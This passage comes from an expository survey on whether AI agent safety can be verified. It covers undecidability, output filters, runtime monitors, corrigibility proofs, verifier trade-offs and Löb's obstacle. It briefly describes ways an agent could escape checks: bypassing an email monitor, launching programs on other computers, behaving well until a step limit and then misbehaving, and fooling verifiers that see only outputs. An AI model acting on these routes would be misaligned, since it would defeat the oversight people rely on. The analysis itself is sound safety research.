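- The program may let the model read and write an external memory that can grow. The system can then simulate any Turing machine.

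The system also has the power of a Turing machine if the model can add up to two tokens for each one deleted, because the queue of tokens can then grow. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) uses such a queue to simulate a universal Turing machine with 2,027 rules. It reports a prompt with which Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied every rule correctly.

### A bounded reply in an endless loop

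Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, gives an example with an external memory. The model is Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, and the loop simulates a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. The memory holds a prompt for each state, the contents of the tape, the position `i` of the machine's head, and the current instruction `op`. In outline, the program is:

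```
repeat:
    if op = halt: stop
    take the prompt for state op
    fill in the symbol on square i
    reply = model(prompt)
    carry out the assignments in reply
```

For example, if the machine is in state A and reads 0, the model's reply sets `op` to B, writes 0 on the square and adds 1 to `i`. Each reply is one short line. The code that reads the replies only matches simple patterns, so that it doesn't do the computing.

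The machine has 15 states and two symbols, but one state ignores the symbol it reads, so the model can receive only 29 prompts. Schuurmans ran the model on all 29 and found every reply correct. Because the model always outputs the most probable token, these runs show every reply it will ever give in this loop.

Even so, no algorithm can decide from the starting contents of the memory whether the loop will stop. Only one of the 29 replies, the one for state J reading 1, stops the machine. If a designer changes the system so that this reply also deletes the user's files, deciding whether the agent will ever delete them is the halting problem for a universal machine, although the 29 checks cover every possible reply. As with `HaltHarm`, the undecidability depends on what the agent does once the simulated machine stops. If none of the 29 replies can delete anything, the same checks prove that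 the agent never deletes a file, even though the loop is still Turing-complete.

If no possible reply performs a banned action, an agent that runs the model in a loop will not perform it either. A ban on a word is harder to check this way, because the agent might assemble the word from letters in different replies.

Qiao and colleagues prove more generally that for every Turing machine there is an agent, made of two fixed-precision transformers, that simulates it. One transformer decides whether to continue, and the other carries out the next step. If the machine has $k$ states, each reply has length of order $\log k$, however long the input or the calculation. The agent's memory grows with the number of steps.

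### What deployed agents have

The simulation needs unlimited steps and memory, but not unlimited precision, because the tape is outside the model. An agent that only summarises its past lacks this memory however long it runs, while an agent that can read and write files has memory limited only by the size of the disk. Cui and colleagues point out that an agent whose tools can run arbitrary Python programs is Turing-complete regardless of which model it uses. The number of steps depends on the surrounding program, which may run until the task is finished or stop after a set number of calls.

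The proofs also assume that every reply is correct. Schuurmans reports that some other models failed, and that he could not get reliable replies to prompts with an "else" branch. Qiao and colleagues tested three models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. For expressions with 30 operations, working step by step in a loop was 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate than giving a single reply. But one model, GLM4.5-air, still failed on 216 of the 1,300 expressions when run as an agent. A loop with an unreliable model may thus compute something other than its designer intended, but that gives no general reason to expect its behaviour to be easier to predict.

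### Which questions an algorithm can answer

The question is whether a system ever takes some forbidden action, such as deleting a file, either on a given input or on any possible input. The table assumes fixed precision, a fixed context window and tools that always finish. "Decidable" means that one algorithm answers the question correctly for every system of that kind.

| System | On a given input | On any input |
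|---|---|---|
| A single reply of limited length | decidable | decidable |
| A loop with a step limit | decidable | decidable |
| An endless loop that only summarises | decidable | decidable |
| An endless loop with a queue that never grows | decidable | undecidable |
| An endless loop with memory that can grow | undecidable | undecidable |

For a single reply, every property of the model's behaviour is decidable, because there are finitely many prompts and each reply has limited length. If the program chooses tokens at random, one can check every reply with a nonzero probability. But a window of 4,096 tokens and a vocabulary of only 1,000 allow $10^{12{,}288}$ full prompts, so nobody can try them all.

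With a step limit, the agent can read only a limited part of its input and memory, so again there are finitely many cases. Questions about eventual behaviour, such as whether the agent answers every request, become questions about what it does before the limit. The limit must also apply to the agent's tools, because a single step may never end if the agent can start a Python program and wait indefinitely for it. Some proposals for checkable agents therefore force the whole system to halt.

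With a queue that never grows, whether the agent ever takes the forbidden action is decidable for a given input, as it is for any computer with fixed memory. It is undecidable for all inputs together, because inputs can be arbitrarily long. For any machine $M$ and input $w$, one can build an agent that takes the forbidden action if and only if its input is a complete record of $M$ running on $w$ and stopping. The agent needs no more memory to check the record than the record occupies, and such a record exists exactly when $M$ stops on $w$.

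If the memory can grow, the agent is subject to the same limits as programs in general. Running the agent can confirm that it takes the forbidden action, but no procedure can confirm for every safe agent that it never will.

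## Systems designed to be checkable

The undecidability results concern algorithms that must judge any system they are given. Designers can instead build a system whose safety is easy to check. They can filter its output, limit its number of steps, or add a monitor that stops it before it does something forbidden. How well these measures work depends on the kind of harm, and several critics argue that undecidability returns in another form.

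### Proved parts and a judge

Melo, Máximo and colleagues infer from Rice's theorem that alignment should come from a system's architecture, because nobody can check it in an arbitrary finished model (*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, 2024; journal version *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, 2025). They assume that a *judge* already exists, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. A model is aligned if the judge accepts its output on every input. They acknowledge that writing the judge is the main practical difficulty.

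One proposal is to start from a finite set of models that have a desired property and operations that preserve it, with proofs of both. Everything built from these models using these operations then has the property too. The proofs about the operations matter as much as those about the models. Suppose that $p$ and $q$ are clean programs, meaning that neither ever outputs a forbidden word. A program that chooses between running $p$ and running $q$ is also clean. Passing $p$'s output to $q$ as input gives a clean program too, and would even if $p$ were not clean. But joining their outputs end to end may not give a clean program, because $p$'s output can end with the first half of the word and $q$'s can begin with the second half.

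Melo and colleagues also propose a general form of the output filter. The system runs the model and passes the output to the judge. If the judge rejects it, the system returns a fixed output that the judge accepts. Nobody then has to verify the model, but the model must always stop, and an acceptable replacement must exist for every input. A refusal to answer is usually an acceptable replacement for a chatbot, but not for a system that has to raise alarms about hospital patients.

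A verifier that certifies only filtered models is incomplete because it rejects many aligned programs. However, it still certifies at least one program for every aligned function. If a model is already aligned, the filter never changes its output, so the filtered model computes the same function and the verifier certifies it.

Nothing similar is possible for the property of always stopping. As the diagonal function $D$ showed, a design rule that guarantees stopping excludes some computable total functions, whereas the filter only adds to an aligned model's running time.

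### What a forced stop makes decidable

The judge can assess an output only if the system eventually produces one. A single reply from a language model always ends, because the surrounding program cuts it off after a set number of tokens, but an agent that calls the model in a loop might never stop. Melo and colleagues therefore add a counter for the whole agent, or a parameter that replaces the model's output with a final value after a set number of rounds.

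They also suggest giving the agent a penalty larger than any reward it could earn if it runs past its deadline. This is weaker than a counter, which stops the agent whatever it computes, because a penalty works only if the agent actually maximises its reward. But even a counter doesn't stop a program that the agent has started on someone else's computer.

Melo and colleagues write that guaranteed stopping makes other nontrivial properties decidable. This is false if inputs can be arbitrarily long, because cleanness is undecidable even for programs that always stop. Their claim holds only if inputs have a fixed length or one step limit applies to all inputs. With inputs of $L$ bits, a verifier can run the system on all $2^L$ of them and apply the judge to each output.

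A system with a 20-bit input has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and checking them all at a thousandth of a second each takes about 17 minutes. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{4{,}699}$ possible values. For an agent, the cases multiply with each step that can bring new information, so an agent that receives 20 bits at each of 50 steps has $2^{1{,}000}$ possible histories, or about $10^{301}$. Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems so that the check takes about $2^{80}$ steps, which they describe as tractable, but this would take about 38 million years at a billion steps per second.

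They also discuss the objection that every real computer is finite and so decidable in principle. They answer that checking one computer takes a much bigger one, which would itself need checking by a bigger one still. This exaggerates the memory needed. To find out whether a computer with $m$ bits ever stops, one can simulate it while counting up to $2^m$, which takes only about $2m$ bits. The obstacle is time, because the simulation may have to run for up to $2^m$ steps. They also make clear that forcing a system to stop makes its alignment decidable but doesn't make it aligned, a distinction that the title of the journal version obscures.

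### Harm spread over several outputs

Melo and colleagues note that their judge assesses one output of a language model, so putting the model in a loop can break the guarantee. An agent might read a file of customer records and later send an email to an outside address. A judge that sees one action at a time could reasonably accept both. A monitor that remembers what has happened can do better:

```
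when the agent reads customer records: remember this
when the agent tries to send an email:
    if it has read customer records: stop the agent
```

In 2000, Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce. The monitor watches a single run and can only stop it, so it can enforce only rules whose violations always become visible after finitely many steps and cannot be repaired later. Computer scientists call these rules *safety properties*, a narrower sense of "safety" than the ordinary one. They are "never" claims, like cleanness. No procedure can confirm such claims for all the programs that satisfy them, but a monitor of a few lines may be able to make any program comply.

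The requirement that an agent answer every request is not a safety property, because an answer could still come however long the request has waited. With a deadline, a monitor can detect a late answer, but stopping the agent doesn't produce one. A monitor that can also insert outputs, as the filter does, could send a standard reply if one is acceptable.

Schneider's account also excludes rules that compare different runs. Pérez-Acle's example was a program that must publish the same output whether a secret bit is 0 or 1. A monitor observes only one run, in which the bit has one value, so it cannot compare the two outputs. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding the program to publish anything after it reads the bit. The email monitor enforces a stricter rule of this kind, so it also blocks messages unrelated to the customers.

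A monitor must also intervene early enough. Suppose a drone must never land on a road and never fall. Once it is over a wide motorway without enough charge to get across, it will break the rule whatever it does, so the monitor must stop it before it flies there. If the drone and its surroundings have a known, finite set of states, an algorithm can find the states to avoid. It lists the states that break the rule, then keeps adding states in which every available action might lead to a listed state, until there are no more to add. The monitor then blocks any action that might lead to a listed state.

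This method depends on a model of what will happen next. If an action starts an arbitrary program that the monitor can't later interrupt, the monitor must solve the harming problem to decide whether to allow the action.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and hardware of every size

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that restricting AI to finite systems only moves the undecidability elsewhere. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list exactly the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. A *finite structure* is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as "comes just after". A *first-order sentence* describes a structure using "for all objects", "there is an object" and the usual logical connectives.

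For each Turing machine $M$, the proof uses a sentence $\varphi_M$ that describes a table of $M$'s run, with a row for each moment and a column for each square of the tape. The sentence requires that the first row contain the input, that each later row follow from the previous one by $M$'s instructions, and that $M$ be in its halting state in some row. If $M$ halts, the table is a finite structure in which $\varphi_M$ is true. If $M$ never halts, $\varphi_M$ is true in no finite structure. So $M$ runs forever exactly when "not $\varphi_M$" is true in every finite structure. An algorithm that listed all the sentences true in every finite structure would eventually confirm, for each machine that never halts, that it never halts, which is impossible.

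Gumbau Mezquita treats finite structures as hardware configurations. He accepts that exhaustive search can decide whether a system is safe on any one of them. But he argues that a general AI needs a guarantee for all of them, because it may modify itself and end up in any configuration.

Melo and colleagues' claim is about a system with a fixed input length and a step limit, so the theorem doesn't contradict it. Even a claim about hardware of every size can be easy to prove. For example, a program that ends with an output filter is clean however much memory the computer has. The theorem rules out an algorithm that handles every sentence, but a sentence about a particular design may still have a short proof.

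Self-modification doesn't change this as long as the system stays on the same computer. The text of the program, and of every later version, is part of the computer's memory. A check that covers all $2^m$ states of an $m$-bit memory, with every input that can arrive in each, therefore covers every later version. Gumbau Mezquita's argument depends on the system being able to keep acquiring memory, for example by copying itself to other computers. Preventing that is an engineering problem, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not show that it is impossible to solve.

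He adds that checking even one finite structure can be infeasible. For specifications in a sufficiently expressive logic, the problem is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem solvable with a feasible amount of memory. He claims that if P differs from PSPACE, some specifications have no verification procedure faster than exponential time, but that assumption rules out only polynomial time, and there are running times between the two. Hardness also describes how the computation needed grows over a whole family of specifications. He gives the example of chess, which is finite but has about $10^{44}$ positions. Yet players learn a short method for winning with a king and a rook against a lone king, and they can see why it works without searching nearly that many positions.

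### Certificates for systems that rewrite themselves

In a separate theorem about self-modification, Gumbau Mezquita represents modification by a computable function $\Phi$, which takes the number of any program and returns the number of its successor. He also assumes that if two programs compute the same function, so do their successors. This is a strong assumption for systems that edit their own code, because different code may lead to different edits.

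Let $P$ be a property that neither the program `silent`, which never outputs anything, nor its successor has. Suppose also that some program `q` has $P$ but its successor does not. Then, by the theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its successor both have $P$ or both lack it.

The proof uses the program from the proof of Rice's theorem. This program runs a machine $T$ on an input $w$ and then behaves like `q`. If $T$ never stops, the program and its successor both lack $P$, as with `silent`. If $T$ stops, the program has $P$ and its successor does not, as with `q`.

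From this, Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can take a system already known to have $P$ and decide whether its successor will have it. This doesn't follow, because the first program in the proof isn't known to have $P$. His own example is a counterexample. In it, $P$ is the property of giving an output on every input, and a program's successor gives the same answer as the program on input 0 but runs for ever on all other inputs. No successor has $P$, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct for every system known to have $P$.

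The conclusion does hold for some other kinds of modification. Suppose the successor does on input $n$ what the old program did on input $n+1$, and let $P$ be the property of outputting "fine" on input 0. Suppose also that the old program outputs "fine" on input 0, and on every other input runs $T$ on $w$ before outputting "fine". The old program has $P$, but its successor has it only if $T$ stops on $w$. Whether prediction is possible therefore depends on $\Phi$, which designers may be able to choose.

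Gumbau Mezquita goes further and claims that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute. But if every version of a system must pass its output through the same filter, which no version can alter, then every version is clean, even if the rest of the system keeps changing forever. He acknowledges that restricting $\Phi$ avoids the theorem but says that this sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement, whereas the filter removes only unclean behaviour. Designers could also let an agent accept a change only with a proof that it is safe. Whether the agent could accept a change would then depend on what is provable about that particular successor.

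He also rejects using one AI to supervise another. In his view, an adequate supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises and must also modify itself, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. This argument applies at most to a supervisor that has to understand everything the system might do. A ten-line filter can keep a very large model from outputting a forbidden word, and the filter never has to modify itself.

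### Agents that accept correction

An agent is *corrigible* if it accepts correction by people, including being switched off. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) designs an agent to be corrigible and then considers what a verifier could establish about it after an attacker has altered it.

The agent has separate scores for deferring to a human, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. It maximises a weighted sum of them, with weights $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \dots > \alpha_5$. In the simplest case, it can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for approval. Waiting scores 1 for deference, and the alternatives score $-1$. If the task score always lies between $-B$ and $B$, replacing another move by waiting raises the total by at least

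$$2\alpha_1 - 2\alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5.$$

The designer makes $\alpha_1$ large enough for this to be positive, and the best policy is then always to wait.

In practice, the agent would have to learn these scores, and Nayebi proves that the probability of failure is at most proportional to the error in them. The theorem uses the largest error over all possible histories, although the abstract refers to an average error. Tests can estimate an average, but bounding the error on every history is itself a hard verification problem. In the version for several rounds, adjusting the weights is enough only if the agent values each round less than a third as much as the one before, so a reward five rounds away counts for less than 1/243 of an immediate one. For agents that care more about the future, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards.

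After an attack, the agent could be any program. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent in a given environment has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that works like `HaltHarm`, with a corrigibility violation in place of harm.

Nayebi then makes the stronger claim that even a verifier with an *oracle* could not guarantee safety without a time limit. An oracle is a black box that always correctly answers questions of a certain kind, such as whether an ordinary program halts. A stronger oracle answers whether programs that can consult the first one halt, and so on. He writes that no finite level in this series is enough.

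For ordinary agents, however, a halting oracle is enough. Suppose the agent and its environment are programs, each random choice has finitely many options, and a violation is recognisable when it occurs. A program can then try all sequences of random choices for more and more steps, halting if it finds a violation. Whether a violation can ever occur is therefore an "eventually" question, which a halting oracle can answer.

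Nayebi reaches his result by letting the agents consult the oracle too. Predicting an agent that has a halting oracle requires a stronger oracle, and giving agents the stronger oracle recreates the problem. The theorem is correct, but it concerns agents that nobody can build if the Church-Turing thesis is right. One protocol he has in mind is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. He observes that an algorithm can always check the transcript of a debate. In that case the oracle adds nothing to what a program can do, and the theorem reduces to the original undecidability result.

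The theorem also lists the set of agents that might commit a violation among the "never" questions, but the proof shows this for the set of agents that never will. The difference matters because a procedure can confirm violations in general, but not safety.

### Checking a fixed number of steps

Nayebi suggests checking only the first $H$ steps of an agent's run. He claims that a randomised algorithm can efficiently decide whether the probability of a violation within those steps is exactly zero. The algorithm simulates the agent many times, adds random noise to each result to protect private data, and reports "safe" if the average is below ¼. But an agent that commits a violation in 10% of runs would usually pass this test.

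Running more simulations would not establish that the probability of a violation is exactly zero. For example, suppose the environment randomly chooses the truth values of 100 variables in a logical formula, and the agent commits a violation if those values satisfy the formula. If only one combination does, the probability of a violation is about $10^{-30}$, and in practice no simulation will show one. An efficient randomised test for exact zero could decide whether any given formula can be satisfied, and most researchers doubt that such a test exists.

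The question is still decidable, because a verifier can check all the random choices in $H$ steps, though there may be exponentially many. Sampling takes less computation but supports a weaker claim. If 3,000 independent runs show no violation, the violation rate is below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million runs without a violation. The estimate applies only to the simulated environment and the first $H$ steps. An agent that counts its steps could behave well until then and misbehave at step $H+1$, unless something forces it to stop.

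### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable (able to run in polynomial time) at once, although any two are possible together. Exact verifiers for neural networks are not tractable, verifiers that calculate only rough bounds are not complete, and a verifier that certifies everything is not sound.

Gumbau Mezquita presents the same trilemma but applies it to finite systems as well, basing it on PSPACE-hardness and Trakhtenbrot's theorem. His version therefore depends on asking about all finite structures or all specifications at once. Agarwal, by contrast, accepts that the undecidability results do not cover deployed language models, because their context windows and precision are fixed, and relies on the NP-hardness of verifying networks for those models.

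Agarwal also has a statistical argument, which is supposed to hold even if P equals NP. A fast verifier can test only a limited number of inputs. An aligned system and an unaligned one may agree on all of these, in which case the verifier gives both the same verdict and is wrong about one. In the paper's example, a classifier takes a number between 0 and 1, outputs 1 if it is greater than $\theta$, and counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. A verifier that tests no number between 0.04 and 0.06 can't distinguish $\theta = 0.04$ from $\theta = 0.06$.

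But under the paper's definition, the verifier receives the system itself, so it can read $\theta$ and compare it with 0.05. That check is sound, complete and fast. The statistical argument therefore applies only to verifiers that have access only to a system's outputs. If P equaled NP, an algorithm that reads the weights could verify ReLU networks exactly in polynomial time.

Gumbau Mezquita proves similarly that every verifier of a certain limited kind can be fooled at every stage of a system's evolution. His verifiers also have access only to outputs, and the system that fools them behaves well on exactly the inputs they test. Someone who read the system's code might notice the list of those inputs.

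Agarwal also reports an experiment with a network that has two inputs and 32 hidden neurons, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. A verifier that propagates bounds through the network certified smaller squares covering up to 49% of the area, but failed at 64%. For the whole square, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002. Agarwal presents this as confirming the trilemma, but it instead illustrates how loose simple bounds can be. The 32 neurons divide the plane into at most 529 regions where the network is linear, and a complete verifier could easily check them all.

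If P differs from NP, the trilemma holds for exact verification of ReLU networks as a class. Designers of checkable systems usually respond by giving up completeness. How much acceptable behaviour this excludes depends on the property. An output filter excludes none, but a forced stop excludes every task that takes longer than the limit.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) describes a strategic trilemma in which developers can limit what their systems can express, accept risks that they can't verify, or find approaches to safety that don't rely on verification. One of Yao's reasons for pessimism is that safe policies make up at most $2^{-2^m}$ of all possible policies. This rarity doesn't show that a safe policy is hard to write, because programmers don't choose functions at random. There are $2^{2^m}$ functions from $m$ bits to a yes-or-no answer, so any particular one is that rare, including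 the function that tests whether a number is even, which is easy to write.

### Arguing that one system is safe enough

Agarwal recommends that every safety claim state which of the three properties it gives up, what the guarantee covers and what it doesn't. Engineers in safety-critical industries already make arguments of this kind, called *safety cases*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case doesn't need an algorithm that works for every system, because it concerns one system and one use of it.

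A company might argue in this way that its agent will not email customer records to outsiders. It could prove that the monitor blocks every email after the agent has read the records, inspect the network settings to show that all email passes through the monitor, and test that the agent stops after 200 steps. It could then use simulations to estimate how often something else goes wrong. The proof about the monitor may be only a few lines long. The claim about the network settings is more likely to fail. If the agent found a way to send email that bypassed the monitor, the proof would still be valid, but the records would leak.

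## What can be proved about one given program

A safety case concerns one system. CSER likewise replied to the harming theorem that engineers need to verify only the programs they choose. Undecidability theorems don't rule this out, because they are about infinite classes of programs. But a single program can still be impossible to verify from a given set of axioms, and mathematicians have written such programs.

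### A right answer that nobody can identify

As with the Fermat program, a yes-or-no question about any single program is trivially decidable in classical logic, but constructive mathematicians do not accept the argument. The same argument works for any finite collection of programs. For ten programs, there are 1,024 possible lists of answers, so if 1,024 programs each print a different list, one of them prints the correct list.

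This doesn't help someone deciding whether to release a system, who needs a reason to believe one answer over the other. The strongest reason is a proof, so the useful question about a given program is what can be proved about it, and from which axioms.

One program can also raise infinitely many questions, one for each input. No algorithm can determine which inputs lead `HaltHarm` to harm people, but whether it ever harms anyone is a single question, and the answer is obviously yes. "This chatbot never outputs the forbidden word, whatever the prompt" is also a single claim, and a proof of it would cover every prompt without classifying each one separately.

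### Incompleteness from the halting problem

A *formal theory* $T$ consists of axioms and rules of inference, chosen so that a program can check whether a given text is a correct proof. The theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Suppose some sound theory proved every true statement of the form "$M$ never stops on $w$". The following program would then decide halting:

```
decide(M, w):
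    for n = 1, 2, 3, ...:
        run M on w for n steps
        if M has stopped: answer "stops"
        check the first n texts
        if one is a proof in T that M never stops on w:
            answer "never stops"
```

If $M$ stops, the program eventually detects this. If $M$ never stops, a proof exists, and the program eventually reaches it. Because $T$ is sound, no such proof exists for a machine that stops, so the program's answer is always right. But no program decides halting, so every sound theory fails to prove some true statement of this form. It can't prove the opposite either, because the opposite is false. This is a version of Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931. A sound theory must leave infinitely many such statements unproved, because if there were only finitely many, they could all be added as axioms.

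The argument doesn't identify a machine that $T$ cannot settle, but self-reference does. Let `seek` be a program that obtains its own text and searches for a proof about itself:

```
seek:
    go through all proofs in T
    if one proves that seek never stops: stop
```

If `seek` stopped, $T$ would have proved a false statement, as bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* explains for machines of this kind. So if $T$ is sound, `seek` never stops, and $T$ does not prove that it never stops.

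This argument proves that `seek` never stops, but it assumes that $T$ is sound. The proof needs only the weaker assumption that $T$ is *consistent*, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. If `seek` stopped, $T$ would have proved that it never stops, and $T$ could also prove that it stops by setting out the run step by step. A theory with enough arithmetic can formalize this reasoning, so $T$ proves "if $T$ is consistent, `seek` never stops". If $T$ also proved its own consistency, it would prove that `seek` never stops, which a consistent theory can't do. So no consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

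Gumbau Mezquita infers from Gödel's first theorem that any framework adequate for reasoning about a general AI will be unable to prove some true safety guarantees. This holds for some programs, but the theorem doesn't show that the AI somebody has built is one of them. Every true guarantee can also be proved in some theory. For example, adding the axiom "$T$ is consistent" to $T$ gives a stronger theory that proves `seek` never stops. One could also take "`seek` never stops" as an axiom, but this helps as little as the program that always prints the right answer, because people need a reason to accept the axioms in the first place.

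### Machines that set theory cannot settle

Almost all of modern mathematics can be carried out in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) describes a machine $Z$ with 7,910 states and two symbols. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that $Z$ runs for ever. $Z$ starts on a blank tape, so none of the difficulty comes from the input.

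The simplest design would be a machine that lists everything ZFC proves and stops if it finds a contradiction. It would run forever exactly when ZFC is consistent, and ZFC can't prove its own consistency. But Yedidia and Aaronson expected that a machine containing the axioms and the rules of logic would need a huge number of states. Their machine instead looks for a counterexample to a statement about graphs by the logician Harvey Friedman. If that statement is true, ZFC is consistent. They also saved states by writing most of the program onto the tape, where a single group of states interprets it.

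According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, Friedman never published a proof of the result that $Z$ relies on. This no longer matters much, because later machines do not rely on that result. Stefan O'Rear produced one with 1,919 states in the same month, and Andrew Wade had reached 432 by August 2025. Four new records followed between 11 and 21 October 2026, with 335, 254, 230 and 215 states. The discoverers of the last three used AI models to find the machine or to write a computer-checkable proof about it. The 215-state machine can be written as a table of 430 instructions, and ZFC cannot prove that it runs for ever.

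Some of the reduction in states came from replacing ZFC with simpler axioms that are consistent exactly when ZFC is. Wade's machine omits the axiom of regularity, for example. The theory behind the 230-state machine seems to have just one axiom scheme, according to theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon.

Whether a machine can be proved to run for ever depends on the theory used. BusyBeaverWiki also lists a 372-state machine that searches for a contradiction in axioms just strong enough for Peano arithmetic, the usual theory of the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can't prove that this machine runs for ever, but ZFC can, because ZFC proves those axioms consistent. In November 2026 theHigherGeometer relayed news of a 192-state machine that halts exactly if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. That is fewer than 215 states, but it doesn't break the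 record for ZFC, because New Foundations is a weaker theory.

These machines also show that a problem can be decidable even if ZFC cannot prove which program decides it. Let $BB(k)$ be the largest number of steps that any $k$-state, two-symbol machine takes before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape. A program that contains the number $BB(7910)$ can decide whether any given 7,910-state machine stops by running it for that many steps. But Yedidia and Aaronson point out that ZFC cannot prove the value of $BB(7910)$. Such a proof, together with a record of $Z$ running for that many steps without stopping, would prove that $Z$ never stops.

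A designer could create the same obstacle in an AI agent by instructing it to delete the user's files if it ever finds a contradiction in ZFC. The agent would almost certainly be harmless, but ZFC could not prove that. Removing the instruction would fix this. The known examples are all programs deliberately built around a statement already known to be unprovable, so they give little reason to expect the same trouble in a program written for another purpose. Such a program usually works for reasons its programmer had in mind, and those reasons rarely require anything like the full strength of set theory.

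### Proofs that people have found

One such program is seL4, an operating-system *kernel*, the part that controls memory and decides what other programs may do. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. It follows that every request to the kernel finishes, although no algorithm can decide this for C programs in general. A computer checked the proof, which was about 200,000 lines long, and the work took about 20 person-years. The team wrote the kernel with the proof in mind and avoided features of C that would have made the proof harder.

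The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some 600 lines of assembly code were correct, though later work extended it to the compiled program. The proof also needed an exact specification, which exists for a kernel but not for most of what people want from a language model. The forbidden-word property is unusually easy to state.

Another success covers every machine with five states. The preprint *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, announced in BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2025), proves that $BB(5)$ is 47,176,870. The proof establishes whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. For most of the machines that never stop, short programs show this by recognising patterns of endless behaviour, such as a repeating loop. Each of these programs is a sound but incomplete verifier, and the team proved them correct in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. About a dozen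 machines fitted none of the patterns and needed their own proofs.

The same approach gets stuck at six states. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* singles out a machine called Antihydra, which in effect computes the sequence 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on, where each number is one and a half times the one before, rounded down. It stops if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. The sequence looks as random as coin tosses, so Antihydra very probably runs forever, but nobody has been able to prove that it does, or to show that ZFC can't prove it.

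Much larger machines can be easier to prove things about. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* (2016), Aaronson announced a 5,372-state machine that stops if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is false. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with the help of the AI model Claude. If his proof is correct, the machine never stops.

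His proof consisted of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that his colleagues soon cut this to about 76,000 lines and that independent software checks found no errors, though the proof had not yet been formally recognised. People can accept the proof without trusting Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks every step, and that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in the others because programmers have written it in several languages. An untrusted AI could similarly supply a proof that a particular AI system is safe, provided that people had written and understood the statement to be proved.

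### Löb's theorem

An AI that improves itself might use proofs to decide which changes to accept. It then faces a problem that doesn't arise for seL4, because it has to judge a successor that will also rely on proofs.

Write $\Box P$ for the statement that $T$ proves $P$. One might expect a sound theory to prove $\Box P \to P$ for every $P$, since this only states that what $T$ proves is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a theory with enough arithmetic proves it only when it already proves $P$:

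$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box P \to P, \text{ then } T \vdash P,$$

where $T \vdash P$ means that $T$ proves $P$.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box P \to P$, and add "not $P$" to $T$ as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that $T$ does not prove $P$. It also proves that if $T$ does not prove $P$, then adding "not $P$" to $T$ causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "not $P$" to $T$ leads to a contradiction, $T$ proves $P$.

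Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to self-modifying AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agent takes an action $b$ only if it proves in $T$ that $b$ leads to its goal $G$, written $b \to G$. It considers building a successor that uses the same rule and theory but is better at finding proofs. The agent can't predict which actions the successor will choose, so it needs a general argument that all of them will be good.

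It can prove that the successor will take $b$ only if $T$ proves $b \to G$. To conclude that $b$ really does lead to $G$, it needs

$$\Box(b \to G) \to (b \to G).$$

By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this only for actions where it already proves $b \to G$. The agent would have to find the successor's proofs itself in advance, which would make the successor's greater ability useless. The agent therefore can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

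An agent can accept a successor that uses a weaker theory. If $T$ consists of a theory $S$ and the axiom that everything $S$ proves is true, an agent using $T$ can accept a successor using $S$. But that successor can only accept one with a theory weaker than $S$, so the agents' theories get weaker with each generation. If the first agent's theory was built by adding ten such axioms, one after another, none are left after ten generations.

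The obstacle arises when the agent must approve the successor's actions in advance. If the successor instead presents a proof of $b \to G$, the agent can check the proof and accept its conclusion without assuming that $T$ is sound. The agent can therefore supervise the successor one action at a time, but this delays every action. The obstacle also doesn't arise if the successor's safety doesn't depend on its reasoning, as when an output filter keeps it clean.

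### Repairs for successor agents

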